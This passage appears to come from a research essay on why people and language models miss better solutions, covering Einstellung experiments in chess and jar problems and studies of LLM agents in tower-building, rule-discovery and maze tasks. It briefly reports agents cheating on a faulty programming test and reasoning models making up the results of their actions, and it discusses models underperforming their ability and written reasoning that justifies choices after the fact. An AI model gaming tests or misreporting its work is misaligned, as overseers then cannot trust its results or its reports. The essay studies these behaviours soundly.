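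If a single $9 run succeeds 70% of the time, continuing is much better than starting again, so the short runs probably ended too soon. If it succeeds only 25% of the time, the agent gains little by continuing, as we would expect if it commits early to a bad method and can't abandon it. A satisficer could produce the same result, because it stops at the first good-enough answer in the $9 run but gets three chances across the short runs. However, it would leave much of the $9 unspent, while an agent stuck on a method might use all of it.

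The three short runs may also do hardly better than one. In that case their outcomes aren't independent, most likely because the agent almost always solves some puzzles and almost never solves the others. More runs of the same kind would then be unlikely to solve the puzzles it failed. Researchers would need about 60 puzzles in each condition to reliably distinguish a success rate of 25% from one of 49%.

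A comparison between one long run and several short ones has to match total cost, not the number of steps. If an agent rereads its whole history before every step and is charged for all of it, a run three times as long can cost about nine times as much, so it should be compared with nine short runs. Researchers should also give agents in both conditions the same kind of information about their limits. Otherwise, an agent that knows it has $9 may search until the money is nearly gone, as Zhang and colleagues' small models did, while an agent that doesn't know its limit may run out of money before it answers.

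## What happens when the instructions change

An instruction can help a solver without giving her more time. If the experimenter tells the jar solver that a shorter method exists, she still has one minute, but she now knows that it is worth looking for. Some instructions reveal more than others, and the least informative one that gets her to use the shorter method helps to show why she missed it.

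### From a restated objective to a full solution

The table lists five instructions for the problem with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units, starting with the one that gives away least.

| Instruction | Example | If the solver improves, she probably |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the objective | "Remember, the aim is to use few pours" | Had misread the task or was following a proxy |
| Ask for the best solution | "Find the shortest solution you can" | Had settled for a correct answer |
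| Say that a better one exists | "There is a shorter way" | Had stopped because she expected to find nothing |
| Hint at its kind | "You don't need the biggest jar" | Was looking in the wrong place or had too little time |
| Show it | "Fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3" | Wanted few pours and could carry out the method |

A solver who already understood the task learns nothing from hearing the objective again. If she improves after the experimenter restates it, this suggests that she was aiming at something else, such as applying the formula. Researchers who told chess players to find the shortest mate made the objective clear from the start.

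Telling a solver that a better solution exists tests whether she missed it because she didn't expect to find one. A solver who found no short method during practice may reasonably have stopped checking, but checking is clearly worthwhile once the experimenter says there is one. Luchins's warning "Don't be blind" came close to saying this, since it implied that there was something to see.

A hint about the kind of solution also works like extra time. With three jars, there are six ways to fill one and pour from it into another. A solver who has time to try two of them finds the short method one time in three. If she knows that she doesn't need the biggest jar, only two ways remain, and she is certain to find the short method. The same hint would help a solver whose attention was stuck on the biggest jar, so an improvement at this step fits both limited search and method fixation. Giving another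 group more time and no hint would help separate the two explanations.

When the experimenter shows her the solution, the informative result is a refusal, which points to proxy fixation.

If one person gets all five instructions in turn, she also gets more time at each step and can't forget what she has already heard. It is better to give each instruction to a separate group. This is easy with a language model, because every run can start afresh.

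### Solutions that take something away

In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, Adams, Converse and colleagues (2021) tested whether people think of removing things as readily as they think of adding them. In one task, a Lego figurine stood under a roof that rested on a single block at one corner. Participants had to change the structure so that the roof could hold a heavy brick without crushing the figurine, and each piece they added cost them 10 cents. The cheapest solution was to remove the block, so that the roof sat directly on the wide pillar below.

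According to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*, 40 of 98 participants (41%) removed the block. The instructions for a second group also stated that removing pieces was free, and 60 of 99 (61%) removed the block. With groups of this size, the true difference is probably between 6 and 33 percentage points.

The second group learned nothing new from the extra words. Adams explains in the University of Virginia's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving* that when the researchers quizzed participants, people in both groups knew that removal was free. Suppose a participant has thought of removing the block but decided against it because adding pieces seems safer. Reminding her that removal is free doesn't make adding any less safe, so she should make the same decision again. But if she hasn't thought of removing the block, the mention of removal may bring it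 to mind. The improvement therefore suggests that many people in the first group had not considered removal, rather than considered and rejected it.

We can estimate how many. Let a be the share of people who think of removing the block, and q the share of those people who then choose to do it. The share who remove it is a × q. If the reminder raises a and leaves q alone, then a in the first group was 0.41/0.61, or about two thirds, of its value in the second. Since a can't exceed 100% in the second group, at least a third of the first group had not thought of removal. (Sampling error is large here, and the true minimum could be as low as a tenth.)

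This estimate assumes that the reminder didn't make removal more attractive to people who had already thought of it. It might have, because a participant could take it as a hint to remove something. The first group's instructions may also have directed attention to adding, because they mentioned the price of adding pieces but not of removing them. A third group that read about neither price would show how much of the difference came from each sentence.

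*People systematically overlook subtractive changes* also reports two other results that don't depend on mentioning removal. People missed good removals more often when they had only one chance, rather than several, to notice the drawbacks of adding, and when they were under a higher mental load. A distracted person may well examine fewer ideas, and if additions come to mind first, she will miss more removals. It is hard to see why distraction would strengthen a considered preference for adding.

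Practice had the opposite effect in the water-jar experiments, where it made people miss the short method. The results probably differed because Luchins's recipe worked on every practice problem, whereas repeated attempts at Adams and colleagues' tasks let people see that adding was a poor solution.

A failure to consider removal counts against proxy fixation but is compatible with the other explanations. Adams and colleagues suggest that people examine only a few promising ideas to limit the effort of searching, and may then accept an adequate one. Someone who does this and looks at additions first is satisficing. The effect of mental load also fits limited search, and the effect of briefly mentioning removal fits method fixation.

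Some people probably prefer to add, since 39% left the block in place even with the reminder. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, which compares people with two older OpenAI models, cites evidence that people get more recognition for additions and see subtractions as less creative. Someone who adds pieces for that reason is following a proxy, so the Lego results may well have more than one explanation.

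### Does the finding replicate?

Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024), in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, repeated two of the tasks with adults in Sweden and the United States and with Swedish children aged 9 and 10. Their results were mixed. In the Lego task, which 55 adults completed, the researchers found no bias against removal when they treated adding, removing and doing both as three separate strategies. When they counted doing both as a form of adding, they found a clear bias against solutions that only removed bricks.

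The other task was to make a pattern of green tiles symmetrical across the four quarters of a grid. If one quarter has tiles that the others lack, a person can remove them or add matching tiles to the other three. Juvrud and colleagues suspected that some of the original patterns had looked like unfinished shapes, which people tend to complete. On patterns that didn't look unfinished, adults showed no difference between adding and removing. However, patterns designed to suggest removal didn't reliably make people remove tiles, so a pattern's appearance seems to encourage adding more than removing.

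They also suspected that the original Lego instructions had favoured adding by mentioning it first, but varying the order made no difference.

It is unclear how much these results count against Adams and colleagues. The new instructions told all participants that they could take bricks away and gave them a clear objective, to use as few as possible. If people miss removals because they don't think of them, such instructions should weaken the bias. The samples were also small. Juvrud and colleagues describe Adams's participants as favouring additions even after a reminder about removal, but in the Lego task most reminded participants removed the block.

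A third task, a computer game, produced something more like the Einstellung effect. Players first went through a series of rooms. For some, the door opened only when they put a block on a platform, and for others only when they took one off. In the last room either action worked, and players tended to repeat the one they had learned, so recent experience can favour subtraction as well as addition.

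Other critics question how general the bias is. In their commentary *Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving*, Meyvis and Yoon point out that removals should sometimes be easier to think of, because nobody has to imagine something that isn't there. Fischer, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions*, summarise the finding as a strong preference for adding. That wording hides the most interesting part of the result, that many people had apparently never compared the two options.

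### Language models that stop measuring

To tell whether a language model is holding back, a researcher needs to know what it could have done. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, estimate this by testing a model on the parts of a task separately. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual performance - random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities - random performance)

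where each performance is an average over many attempts. A model that acts at random scores 0, and one that uses its abilities fully scores 1, even if those abilities are too poor to complete the task perfectly. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated the model.

In their simplest task, a model gets three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10% of the block's height. One measurement of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm, which is roughly the average gap between neighbouring heights when there are five blocks. Averaging sixteen measurements reduces the typical error to 0.2 cm.

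The researchers test how well the model can measure by asking it to estimate the height of a single block and recording its errors. They then simulate 10,000 towers by adding errors of that size to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seem tallest. If two random blocks give an average tower of 15 cm, the simulated towers average 17 cm, and the model's real towers average 16.5 cm, then the model's goal-directedness is (16.5 - 15)/(17 - 15), or 0.75.

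Everitt and colleagues also used three harder tasks. In one, the model had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as nearly equal as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. The last task was the same, except that the model also had to measure the blocks.

Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most then arranged the blocks badly, so they had taken too few measurements. The researchers checked separately whether longer conversations explained the drop and found that they didn't. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and started building anyway. Unlike many of the participants in Adams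 and colleagues' study, it had thought of the better strategy, so a reminder like the one used there would have given it no new information.

Stopping after one measurement looks like satisficing. If it is, encouraging the model to try harder should help. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its towers improved, and when they told it that its answer didn't matter, its towers got worse. Even with encouragement, it still performed far below what its measuring ability allowed. Either the encouragement raised its standard only a little, or something else was also holding it back.

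Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained these models to keep their outputs short and finish tasks promptly, and both goals conflict with measuring a block sixteen times. A model that stops early to keep its answer short is pursuing a proxy objective, while one that stops because its estimate seems good enough is satisficing, but both would get the same score.

The scores also depend on the researchers' help. In the three tasks with two towers, the researchers had to nudge the models before all of them reliably understood that their first arrangement might not be the best. This was close to telling them that a better solution existed. Several models then scored as fully goal-directed on dividing the blocks, but they might have scored lower without the nudge.

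These results are old, from runs in March and April 2025. The researchers left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before acting, because those models often made up the results of their own actions. Tests of newer models have used different tasks, such as Ozer and Nti's programming problems, where restating the priorities was enough to stop the cheating.

### Asking for unusual ideas

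Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) later tested prompts meant to make a model search more widely. In *IDEAFix*, they gave five language models 81 short design problems, such as an irrigation system or a way to buy train tickets online. They varied each problem with different adjectives and combined it with 25 prompts. Two prompts served as controls and simply asked for creative solutions. Most of the others followed methods that designers use to get away from familiar ideas, such as brainstorming or TRIZ, a structured approach to invention. Four short prompts, written for language models, asked for ideas outside the usual categories.

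They measured an idea's novelty, on a scale from 0 to 1, by how much its meaning differed from the closest idea the control prompts had produced. The table gives the range across prompts of each kind.

| Kind of prompt | Average novelty | Novelty of the five most novel ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.468 to 0.474 | 0.571 to 0.586 |
| Brainstorming | 0.476 to 0.498 | 0.565 to 0.616 |
| TRIZ | 0.490 to 0.542 | 0.563 to 0.597 |
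| Design Thinking | 0.464 to 0.477 | 0.551 to 0.566 |
| Written for language models | 0.499 to 0.525 | 0.577 to 0.633 |

The short prompts beat most of the elaborate methods. Design Thinking hardly differed from the controls in the detailed results, although Carichon and colleagues state in their main text that every method did better. The gap between the best and worst TRIZ prompts was about as large as the gap between the best short prompt and the controls, so the wording of a prompt could also matter as much as its method.

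The last column is harder to compare, because a longer list is more likely to contain a few very unusual ideas. The TRIZ prompts produced 9 to 12 ideas each, compared with 19 to 24 for the controls. The best short prompt and one of the controls each produced about 24 ideas, so comparing their scores of 0.633 and 0.586 is fairer.

The models could therefore produce less conventional ideas than they normally offered. This doesn't show that they had missed better solutions, because a prompt for "wild" ideas changes the objective from solving the problem to being unusual, and the novelty score doesn't measure whether an irrigation system would work. Different companies' models still gave similar answers, many of them about digital technology, so the prompts widened the search without taking it very far from familiar ideas.

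### Asking for counterexamples

A task with a correct answer avoids this problem. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The solver sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule and has to discover the rule by proposing other triples and learning whether they fit. Suppose the numbers are 12, -36 and -36, and the rule is that all three are even. A solver who guesses that the last two must be equal might try 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6. Both fit the rule, so she never finds out that her guess is wrong. If she tried 2, 4, 6, she would find out at once, because it fits the rule but not her guess.

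The researchers compared three prompts. The baseline only explained the task. "Think in opposites" told the model to pick a feature of the last example, reverse it, and test triples that contradict its current idea as well as ones that confirm it. The "dual goal" prompt called triples that fit the rule DAX and the others MED, and asked for the rule behind each, without giving any of this advice.

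They tested six reasoning models and five models that answered without a chain of thought, all from 2025 or earlier. Three Qwen3 models appear in both groups because their reasoning can be switched on or off. Each model had 45 turns to test triples and announce guesses. The table averages the results over the models in each group. Its last column gives the ratio of tests that contradicted the model's current guess to tests that agreed with it.

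| Models | Prompt | Found the rule | Contradicting tests per agreeing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Baseline | 42% | 0.30 |
| Reasoning | Think in opposites | 55% | 0.46 |
| Reasoning | Dual goal | 57% | 0.65 |
| Non-reasoning | Baseline | 19% | 0.44 |
| Non-reasoning | Think in opposites | 25% | 0.50 |
| Non-reasoning | Dual goal | 13% | 0.46 |

Both prompts clearly changed how the reasoning models searched, and these models found more of the rules. The other models' tests didn't change significantly, and those models found slightly more rules with one prompt and slightly fewer with the other. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement from 42% to 56%, but those figures match the results for the reasoning models alone. Across all eleven models, success rose from about 32% to 39%.

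Some of the non-reasoning models may have been unable to use the evidence they collected, in which case advice about which tests to run wouldn't have helped them. Under the baseline prompt, all of GPT-4o's successes came from its first guess, before it had tested anything.

With the new prompts, the reasoning models found more of the rules without needing more turns, so inability doesn't explain all their failures. But the prompts also made most of them write more per turn. Qwen3-8B's average rose from about 1,100 tokens to 1,700 with one prompt and 2,100 with the other. So the prompts may have worked partly by making the models think longer, which would help a model whose search had been too short.

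A further experiment suggests that much of the difficulty was in thinking of the right rule. Jhaveri and colleagues gave three reasoning models a list of candidate rules and told them each was equally likely. Although the models could now run only four tests, they found the rule in 69% to 79% of cases under the baseline prompt. The advice to think in opposites helped the smallest model but hardly changed the success rates of the other two, even though both ran about twice as many contradicting tests for each agreeing one. But the list made the task much easier. With twelve candidates and five guesses, a model that guessed at random without repeats would succeed 42% of the time.

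The researchers also trained models on transcripts produced with the think-in-opposites prompt, then tested them without the prompt. Qwen3-32B's success rose from 41% to 64%, about as much as it had gained from the prompt itself. The test instructions were the same before and after training, so the gain can't have come from a hint in them or a change in the stated task, and the model had evidently learned a different way of searching.

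### Separating what one sentence does

Suppose the jar solver improves when the experimenter tells her, "Find the shortest solution, and remember that you don't need every jar." This instruction may have corrected her idea of the task, raised her standard, or brought the short method to mind. We can't tell which from her improvement, and it may have done all three.

An experimenter can separate these effects with three sentences that each do mainly one thing:

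1. "Your score is the number of pours, and a lower score is better." This clarifies the objective without asking for more effort.
2. "Keep looking until the minute is up." This stops her from settling for the first correct answer, but it doesn't tell her whether a shorter one exists.
3. "Some problems don't need the biggest jar." This gives a hint about the method without setting a higher standard.

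Including or leaving out each sentence gives eight versions of the instructions. The experimenter can replace each omitted sentence with a neutral one of similar length, such as "The jars are made of clear glass", to keep the versions about the same length. It also helps to write each sentence in several ways, since the TRIZ prompts show how much wording alone can matter.

With 50 runs of each version, each sentence is present in 200 runs and absent from 200. That is enough to reliably detect an average effect of about 13 percentage points if success rates are around 30%. If only the second sentence helps, the solver was probably stopping too early. If the first two help only when they appear together, the solver may have had both the wrong objective and too low a standard.

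The second sentence works only if the solver obeys it, and language models often ignore stopping rules in their prompts. The experimenter should therefore check how long each run lasted, or accept no answer until the minute is up.

The test should include some problems with no shorter solution, such as measuring 100 units with jars that hold 21, 127 and 3. A solver who is searching properly will try other methods on these problems and return to the recipe. If the new instructions make her abandon the recipe for a wrong answer, she may be reacting to a hint that the experimenter wants something different. In that case, the hint may also explain some of her improvement on the other problems.

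The same approach could show why Everitt and colleagues' models took too few measurements. One group of runs would include the sentence "The length of your reply doesn't matter", and another "Make sure your measurements are accurate enough to rank the blocks". If only the first sentence led to more measurements, the models had probably been trying to keep their answers short. If only the second did, they had probably treated rough estimates as good enough.

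## What records of the search reveal

Changing a solver's budget or instructions can show what would have helped her, but not what she was doing before she answered. Caplin and colleagues captured some of that by recording their students' provisional choices. Other researchers have recorded what solvers say as they think, where they look and, for language models, what the network computes before it picks an action.

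### Chess players who settled for five moves

Some of the most detailed records come from chess. In *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet asked 34 strong players to think aloud while they looked for the shortest win in a position, with no time limit. White could win in five moves by smothered mate, a sequence that players learn young, in which White gives up the queen to lure a black piece onto the king's escape square. But a less familiar sequence forces mate in three.

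Players who missed the shorter mate then got a second position, which differed only in the place of one black bishop. The bishop's new square ruled out the smothered mate but not the three-move mate. Another 24 weaker players saw only the second position.

| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Number | Found the three-move mate with both available | Found it with the familiar mate removed |
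|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 6 | 100% | Not tested |
| International Masters | 5 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | 8 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | 8 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | 8 | Not tested | 0% |

The last column rules out inability as an explanation for the experts. Proxy fixation is also unlikely, because the players were told to find the shortest win and all of them kept looking for a shorter one after spotting the smothered mate. A satisficer who wanted only a forced mate would have stopped at the smothered mate.

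Players who missed the shorter, three-move mate stopped looking after a median of 8 or 9 seconds, although they had no time limit. Once the smothered mate was gone, International Masters took 23 seconds on average to find the three-move mate, Masters took 44 and Candidate Masters took 120. The difference between the Candidate Masters' success rates of 0% and 100% is therefore partly a difference between searching for eight seconds and searching for two minutes.

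Bilalić and colleagues reject the idea that the successful players were just more persistent, because those players had also looked for only 7 to 10 seconds. They seem right to reject it, but this doesn't show that the other players would have failed if they had kept looking.

We can estimate how much the early stopping mattered. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, report that experts who saw only the second position found the mate in 37 seconds. Suppose a Candidate Master with no fixation takes 37 seconds on average and has the same chance of finding the mate in each second she searches. Her chance of finding it within 8 seconds is 1 - e^(-8/37), or 19%, so she would usually miss it if she stopped that soon. Eleven such players would all miss it about 9% of the time.

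They may have stopped because they trusted themselves to see a short mate if there was one. When the researchers showed both solutions to 12 other experts, these experts guessed that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one. Suppose a player thinks there is an even chance that a shorter mate exists, and a 59% chance that a quick look would reveal it. After a quick look reveals nothing, she should put the chance that it exists at 0.5 × 0.41 / (0.5 × 0.41 + 0.5), or 29%. If she knew how rarely players like her spot such a mate in a few seconds, she would still put it close to 50% and have more reason to continue. This is satisficing with a mistaken estimate of what further search would yield. (The experts who made the guesses already knew the answer, which probably made it look easier.)

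The short searches also complicate the best-known claim from this experiment, that the familiar five-move mate lowered experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill. International Masters with both mates available did about as well as Class A players with only the shorter one, and Masters about as well as Class B players. This is a very large drop, since under the usual rating formula a player three standard deviations weaker than her opponent would score only about 3%. But the weaker players had no five-move mate to settle for, so they had more reason to keep looking.

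### Where the players looked

To find out why the search failed, Bilalić and colleagues recorded the eye movements of two new groups of Candidate Masters. One group (five players, according to Bilalić and McLeod) saw the position with both mates, and none found the shorter one. The other group saw only the second position, and all found the shorter mate. Three squares mattered only for the smothered mate and four only for the shorter mate, so the researchers could compare how long players looked at each set.

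The players with both mates available said they were looking for something shorter, but their eyes stayed mostly on the smothered-mate squares until they gave up. The other group at first looked about equally at those squares and the ones needed for the shorter mate, then turned to the latter shortly before announcing the answer. When the researchers told the first group what they had missed, one player insisted it must be a different problem, because "I would have noticed such a simple solution."

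These eye movements look like method fixation, but they could also come from double-checking. Chess players usually double-check a winning line before they announce it, and a player who is checking the smothered mate has to look at its squares too.

Better evidence of fixation comes from how long players took once the smothered mate was gone. A satisficer who loses her good-enough answer should start looking again, and having just studied a nearly identical position might even help her. But players who had first seen the position with both mates took 78 seconds to find the shorter one, about twice as long as players who had not seen that position. The smothered mate evidently kept interfering with their search even though it no longer worked.

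If we use 78 seconds instead of 37 in the earlier calculation, the chance of success within eight seconds falls from 19% to 10%. By this estimate, stopping early reduced the players' chance of success more than fixation did. But the smothered mate may well have held their attention more strongly while it was still on the board, and these times come from small groups.

Sources describe the 37 seconds differently. In Bilalić and McLeod's magazine article, it is the average time that the players with *both* mates took before settling for the smothered mate. If both accounts are right, those players searched about as long as a fresh player needs. Under the same assumptions, the chance that five players without fixation would all miss the other mate is less than 1%, so most of the failures in this group would have to be due to fixation.

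Chess players with greater expertise were less prone to fixation, whereas Sovansky and Ohlsson's students with greater working memory tended to use the shorter method on jar problems less often. This may be because stronger players know more alternatives, while greater working memory just makes the learned method easier to remember.

### When the familiar move is a blunder

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, varied how good the familiar move was. They asked 17 experts and 17 novices (active club players without a rating) to choose White's best move as quickly and accurately as possible, within three minutes. Each of the four positions resembled a well-known checkmate, but one of Black's pieces prevented it. The familiar move was a blunder in three of the positions and still good in the fourth, where a better move existed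 elsewhere on the board.

When the familiar move was good, 8 of the 17 experts and 8 of the 17 novices chose it. When it was a blunder, all of the experts and most of the novices avoided it. With groups this small, the true rates could differ by 30 percentage points in either direction, so the equal numbers don't show that experts and novices are equally vulnerable.

The eye movements followed the same pattern. Players who chose the good familiar move kept looking at its corner of the board, while the nine experts who found the best move gradually looked elsewhere. With the blunders, both experts and novices gradually looked away.

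An aspiration level would explain this. A player stops looking when she finds a good move because it meets her standard, but keeps looking after a blunder because it doesn't. Sheridan and Reingold's instruction to be quick would encourage her to accept a good move. Several experts said afterwards that they weren't sure the familiar move was best, and one said only that it looked promising.

Method fixation explains the result equally well if a familiar idea holds a player's attention only until she sees that it fails. Similarly, Sheridan and Reingold suggest that the blunders gave players feedback and so a reason to look for a new solution. Both a satisficer and a fixated solver should keep searching when their first solution is bad or no longer works.

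Of the 16 players who chose the good familiar move, two experts and four novices wrongly believed that it led to checkmate. Nothing beats checkmate, so even someone determined to find the best move would have stopped there. These six players weren't settling for less than the best. They made a mistake in verifying the move, which a longer search might have corrected.

The second experiment in *Inflexibility of Experts* shows that a familiar move can attract strong players even when it is disastrous. The researchers gave 36 experts up to five minutes per position to find the best move. On the four harder positions, players at International Master level or above found it 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. Success rates were lowest in a position where the familiar move led to a forced loss, so players give up a bad move only if they notice that it is bad.

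Sheridan and Reingold's results therefore limit how much method fixation can explain, but they don't establish that players had an aspiration level. The study also used only one position with a good familiar move, and it always came before the three blunder positions, so something else about that position could explain part of the difference. A clearer test would be to tell players, as soon as they announce the familiar move, that a better one exists. A satisficer should then look around the board, while a fixated player should keep looking in the same corner despite wanting to find the better move.

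Even then, total looking time can be misleading. The experts who found the best move looked back briefly at the familiar corner many times, apparently to see how their new move would affect the pieces there. If only total looking time had been recorded, some of this good planning would have looked like fixation.

### What an agent knows about its maze

The nearest equivalent of an eye tracker for a language model is a probe, a small program trained to read a fact from the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses probes to find out whether an agent that takes a wrong turn is pursuing the wrong goal or has an inaccurate internal map of its surroundings.

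The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. It received text drawings of mazes between 7 and 15 cells wide and had to walk to a goal one step at a time. Each drawing showed the whole maze, so the agent did not need to explore. A probe identified the contents of about 70% of the cells from activations recorded just before the agent began to reason. Its estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were less than two steps off on average, but it often missed walls.

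The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct on the map. The figure was 88% in mazes with few walls and 37% in the densest ones. If the map shows what the agent believed, the agent made these moves because it was sensibly trying to reach the goal but had misread the layout, which counts against proxy fixation.

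The map probably doesn't show this accurately. Overall, 82.5% of the agent's moves were correct on the decoded map and about 87% in the real maze. If the agent had been following the map, we would expect the share to be higher on the map. The researchers think this happened because they reduced the probe's blurred estimates to one position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps fitted the moves better than the real maze did, but more candidates also make it easier for any move to count as correct.

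Some of the agent's other mistakes look more like pursuit of a proxy. One set of mazes included a key that opened nothing. The agent reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it toward the key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. When two equally short paths led to the goal, the agent took the one with the key 67% of the time. This shows a preference for the key but not proxy fixation, because taking that path added no steps.

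### Knowing the facts and choosing badly

An agent can also have the right map and goal but still move the wrong way. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, 2026) tried to measure this with the same model. They recorded 3,194 decisions in a single 9-by-9 maze, where the agent had to fetch a key and open a door on its way to the goal.

Probes estimated how likely the agent thought it was to be in each possible situation, s, including its position and whether it had the key. To estimate what the agent valued, the researchers gave each situation a value, g, and adjusted the values until the agent's actual moves became as probable as possible under a Boltzmann model. They then calculated the belief-action gap:

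R = (highest expected g from any move) - (expected g from the move the agent made)

Each expected value is an average over the situations the agent might think it is in. Suppose it is 80% sure that it is in cell X and otherwise thinks it is in cell Y. Moving up is worth 3 from X and 0 from Y, so its expected value is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4. Moving left is worth 1 from X and 2 from Y, so its expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. If the agent moves left, the gap is 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2, because its choice doesn't fit its own beliefs and values.

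If the agent knew its position, it would move up from X and left from Y, for an average of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8. Knowing its position is worth 2.8 - 2.4 = 0.4, which Okcu and colleagues call the expected value of perfect state information. Adding this to the gap gives 1.6, the agent's total expected loss from moving left.

One experiment compared moves the model was forced to make at once with moves it made after reasoning. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27, even though the probes read the agent's position less accurately afterwards. The value of better information rose from 0.21 to 0.31. So reasoning seems to have brought the moves closer to the agent's beliefs and values without giving it a more accurate picture of the maze.

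The estimated values are a weak point. In situations held back for testing, they predicted 29% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. A large gap may therefore mean that the agent acted against its values, or just that the researchers estimated those values badly. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two averages may not be on quite the same scale.

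The model's answers to direct questions don't depend on these values. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall but correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues offer these cases only as illustrations. More systematically, they tracked the model's preferred move during its reasoning and asked it six questions about its current situation at each point. In 66 of the 161 cases where its preference changed from a correct move to a wrong one, all six answers stayed correct.

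Limited search could still explain these failures, even though ignorance of the facts does not. A model asked whether the cell to its left is a wall has to work that out to answer, but a model choosing a move might never check. A correct answer therefore shows that the model could work out the fact, not that it had done so when it moved. Okcu and colleagues warn that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

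Both teams also tried to change the agent's moves by editing its activations, with little success. Okcu and colleagues' most direct attempt to steer the model toward a particular move worked 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random edit of the same size. A probe can therefore find information that the agent doesn't use, or that it uses in a way the researchers haven't located, which weakens a decoded map as evidence about the cause of a mistake.

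### How far to trust written reasoning

Most language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers have a record similar to the chess players' spoken thoughts. Ozer and Nti's judges relied on this text to conclude that nearly all the cheating agents had noticed the faulty test. Such text reveals more if the written reasoning affects the agent's choice and includes everything else that affects it.

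Okcu and colleagues tested the first point by giving the model a maze and part of its reasoning from a different decision, which had led to another move. The borrowed reasoning influenced the model's choice. When the model had to choose immediately, it gave the move that matched this reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the move it had originally made in that maze only 13% to 17%.

The reasoning text was a less reliable guide to when and why the model chose. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points in 1,276 decisions and made the model pick a move each time. Its preference typically settled about halfway through. In 753 decisions the text declared a choice, and in all but one of them the preference had already settled, typically 523 tokens earlier. Okcu and colleagues cite two other 2026 papers, by Boppana and others and by Scalena and others, which also found that models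 can settle on an answer well before they finish reasoning.

Arguments late in the text, such as a reason for rejecting an alternative in the last paragraph, may therefore have played no part in the decision and only justify it afterwards. Earlier passages deserve more trust, since the preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. But the model can lean towards a move before it writes anything. In the earlier maze study, a probe at that point could predict the next move 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

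What a model mentions is usually better evidence than what it leaves out. A model that correctly describes the conflict between a test and a specification must have detected it, whatever it does next. But an agent can consider a strategy without mentioning it. Suppose half of the agents that miss a strategy had considered it, and agents that consider a strategy mention it 70% of the time. If the text doesn't mention the strategy, there is still a 23% chance that the agent considered it. If agents mention only 30% of the strategies they consider, the chance is 41%.

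People's reports have the same weakness. The chess players truthfully said they wanted a shorter mate, but didn't know their attention had stayed on the longer one.

### Alternatives that solvers miss, reject or forget

A record is most useful when it shows what happened to the better strategy.

| What the record contains | Likely explanations | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the better strategy | Limited search, satisficing or method fixation | Whether any budget was left, and where the search went |
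| A mention and a reason for rejecting it | Proxy fixation if the reason serves another goal, or a misjudgement if the reason is false | Whether the choice changes when the reason no longer applies |
| A mention that the solver never returns to | Satisficing, or losing track during a long task | Whether a reminder changes the choice |

If a solver never mentions the better strategy, the rest of the record can show whether she ran out of budget, stopped early or kept returning to the same idea. The chess players who missed the three-move mate stopped early and also kept looking at the familiar squares. Proxy fixation remains possible, because a solver with the wrong goal may never search the options that include the better strategy.

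A solver's stated reason for rejecting a strategy can show that it has the wrong goal, as when a programming agent says that it must pass a faulty test to have its work accepted. But solvers with the right goal also reject good strategies. The third experiment in *Inflexibility of Experts* gave 12 specialists in one chess opening up to ten minutes for each of three similar positions. A standard plan was correct in the first. In the second, a bishop on a different square made the plan fail, and all the players rightly avoided it. In the third, the bishop was still there, but a knight had moved and the plan worked again.

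Four of the five grandmasters found the plan in the third position, and the other eight players did not. Most of the players mentioned it while thinking aloud but dismissed it as bad. They wanted the best move and had thought of the plan, so neither proxy fixation nor a failure to think of it explains the miss. The successful players were dissatisfied with the other plans too, so they went back to this one and examined it more closely. The rest may not have searched that line far enough, perhaps because the bishop had just led them to conclude that the plan didn't work.

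Solvers can also drop a strategy without rejecting it. In Everitt and colleagues' tower-building task, Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested measuring each block several times but then dropped the idea. It may have decided that one measurement was good enough, or lost track of the suggestion. Reminding the model of its suggestion just before it builds would help to show which happened. If it had forgotten, it should go back and measure, but if it was satisfied with one measurement, it might carry on.

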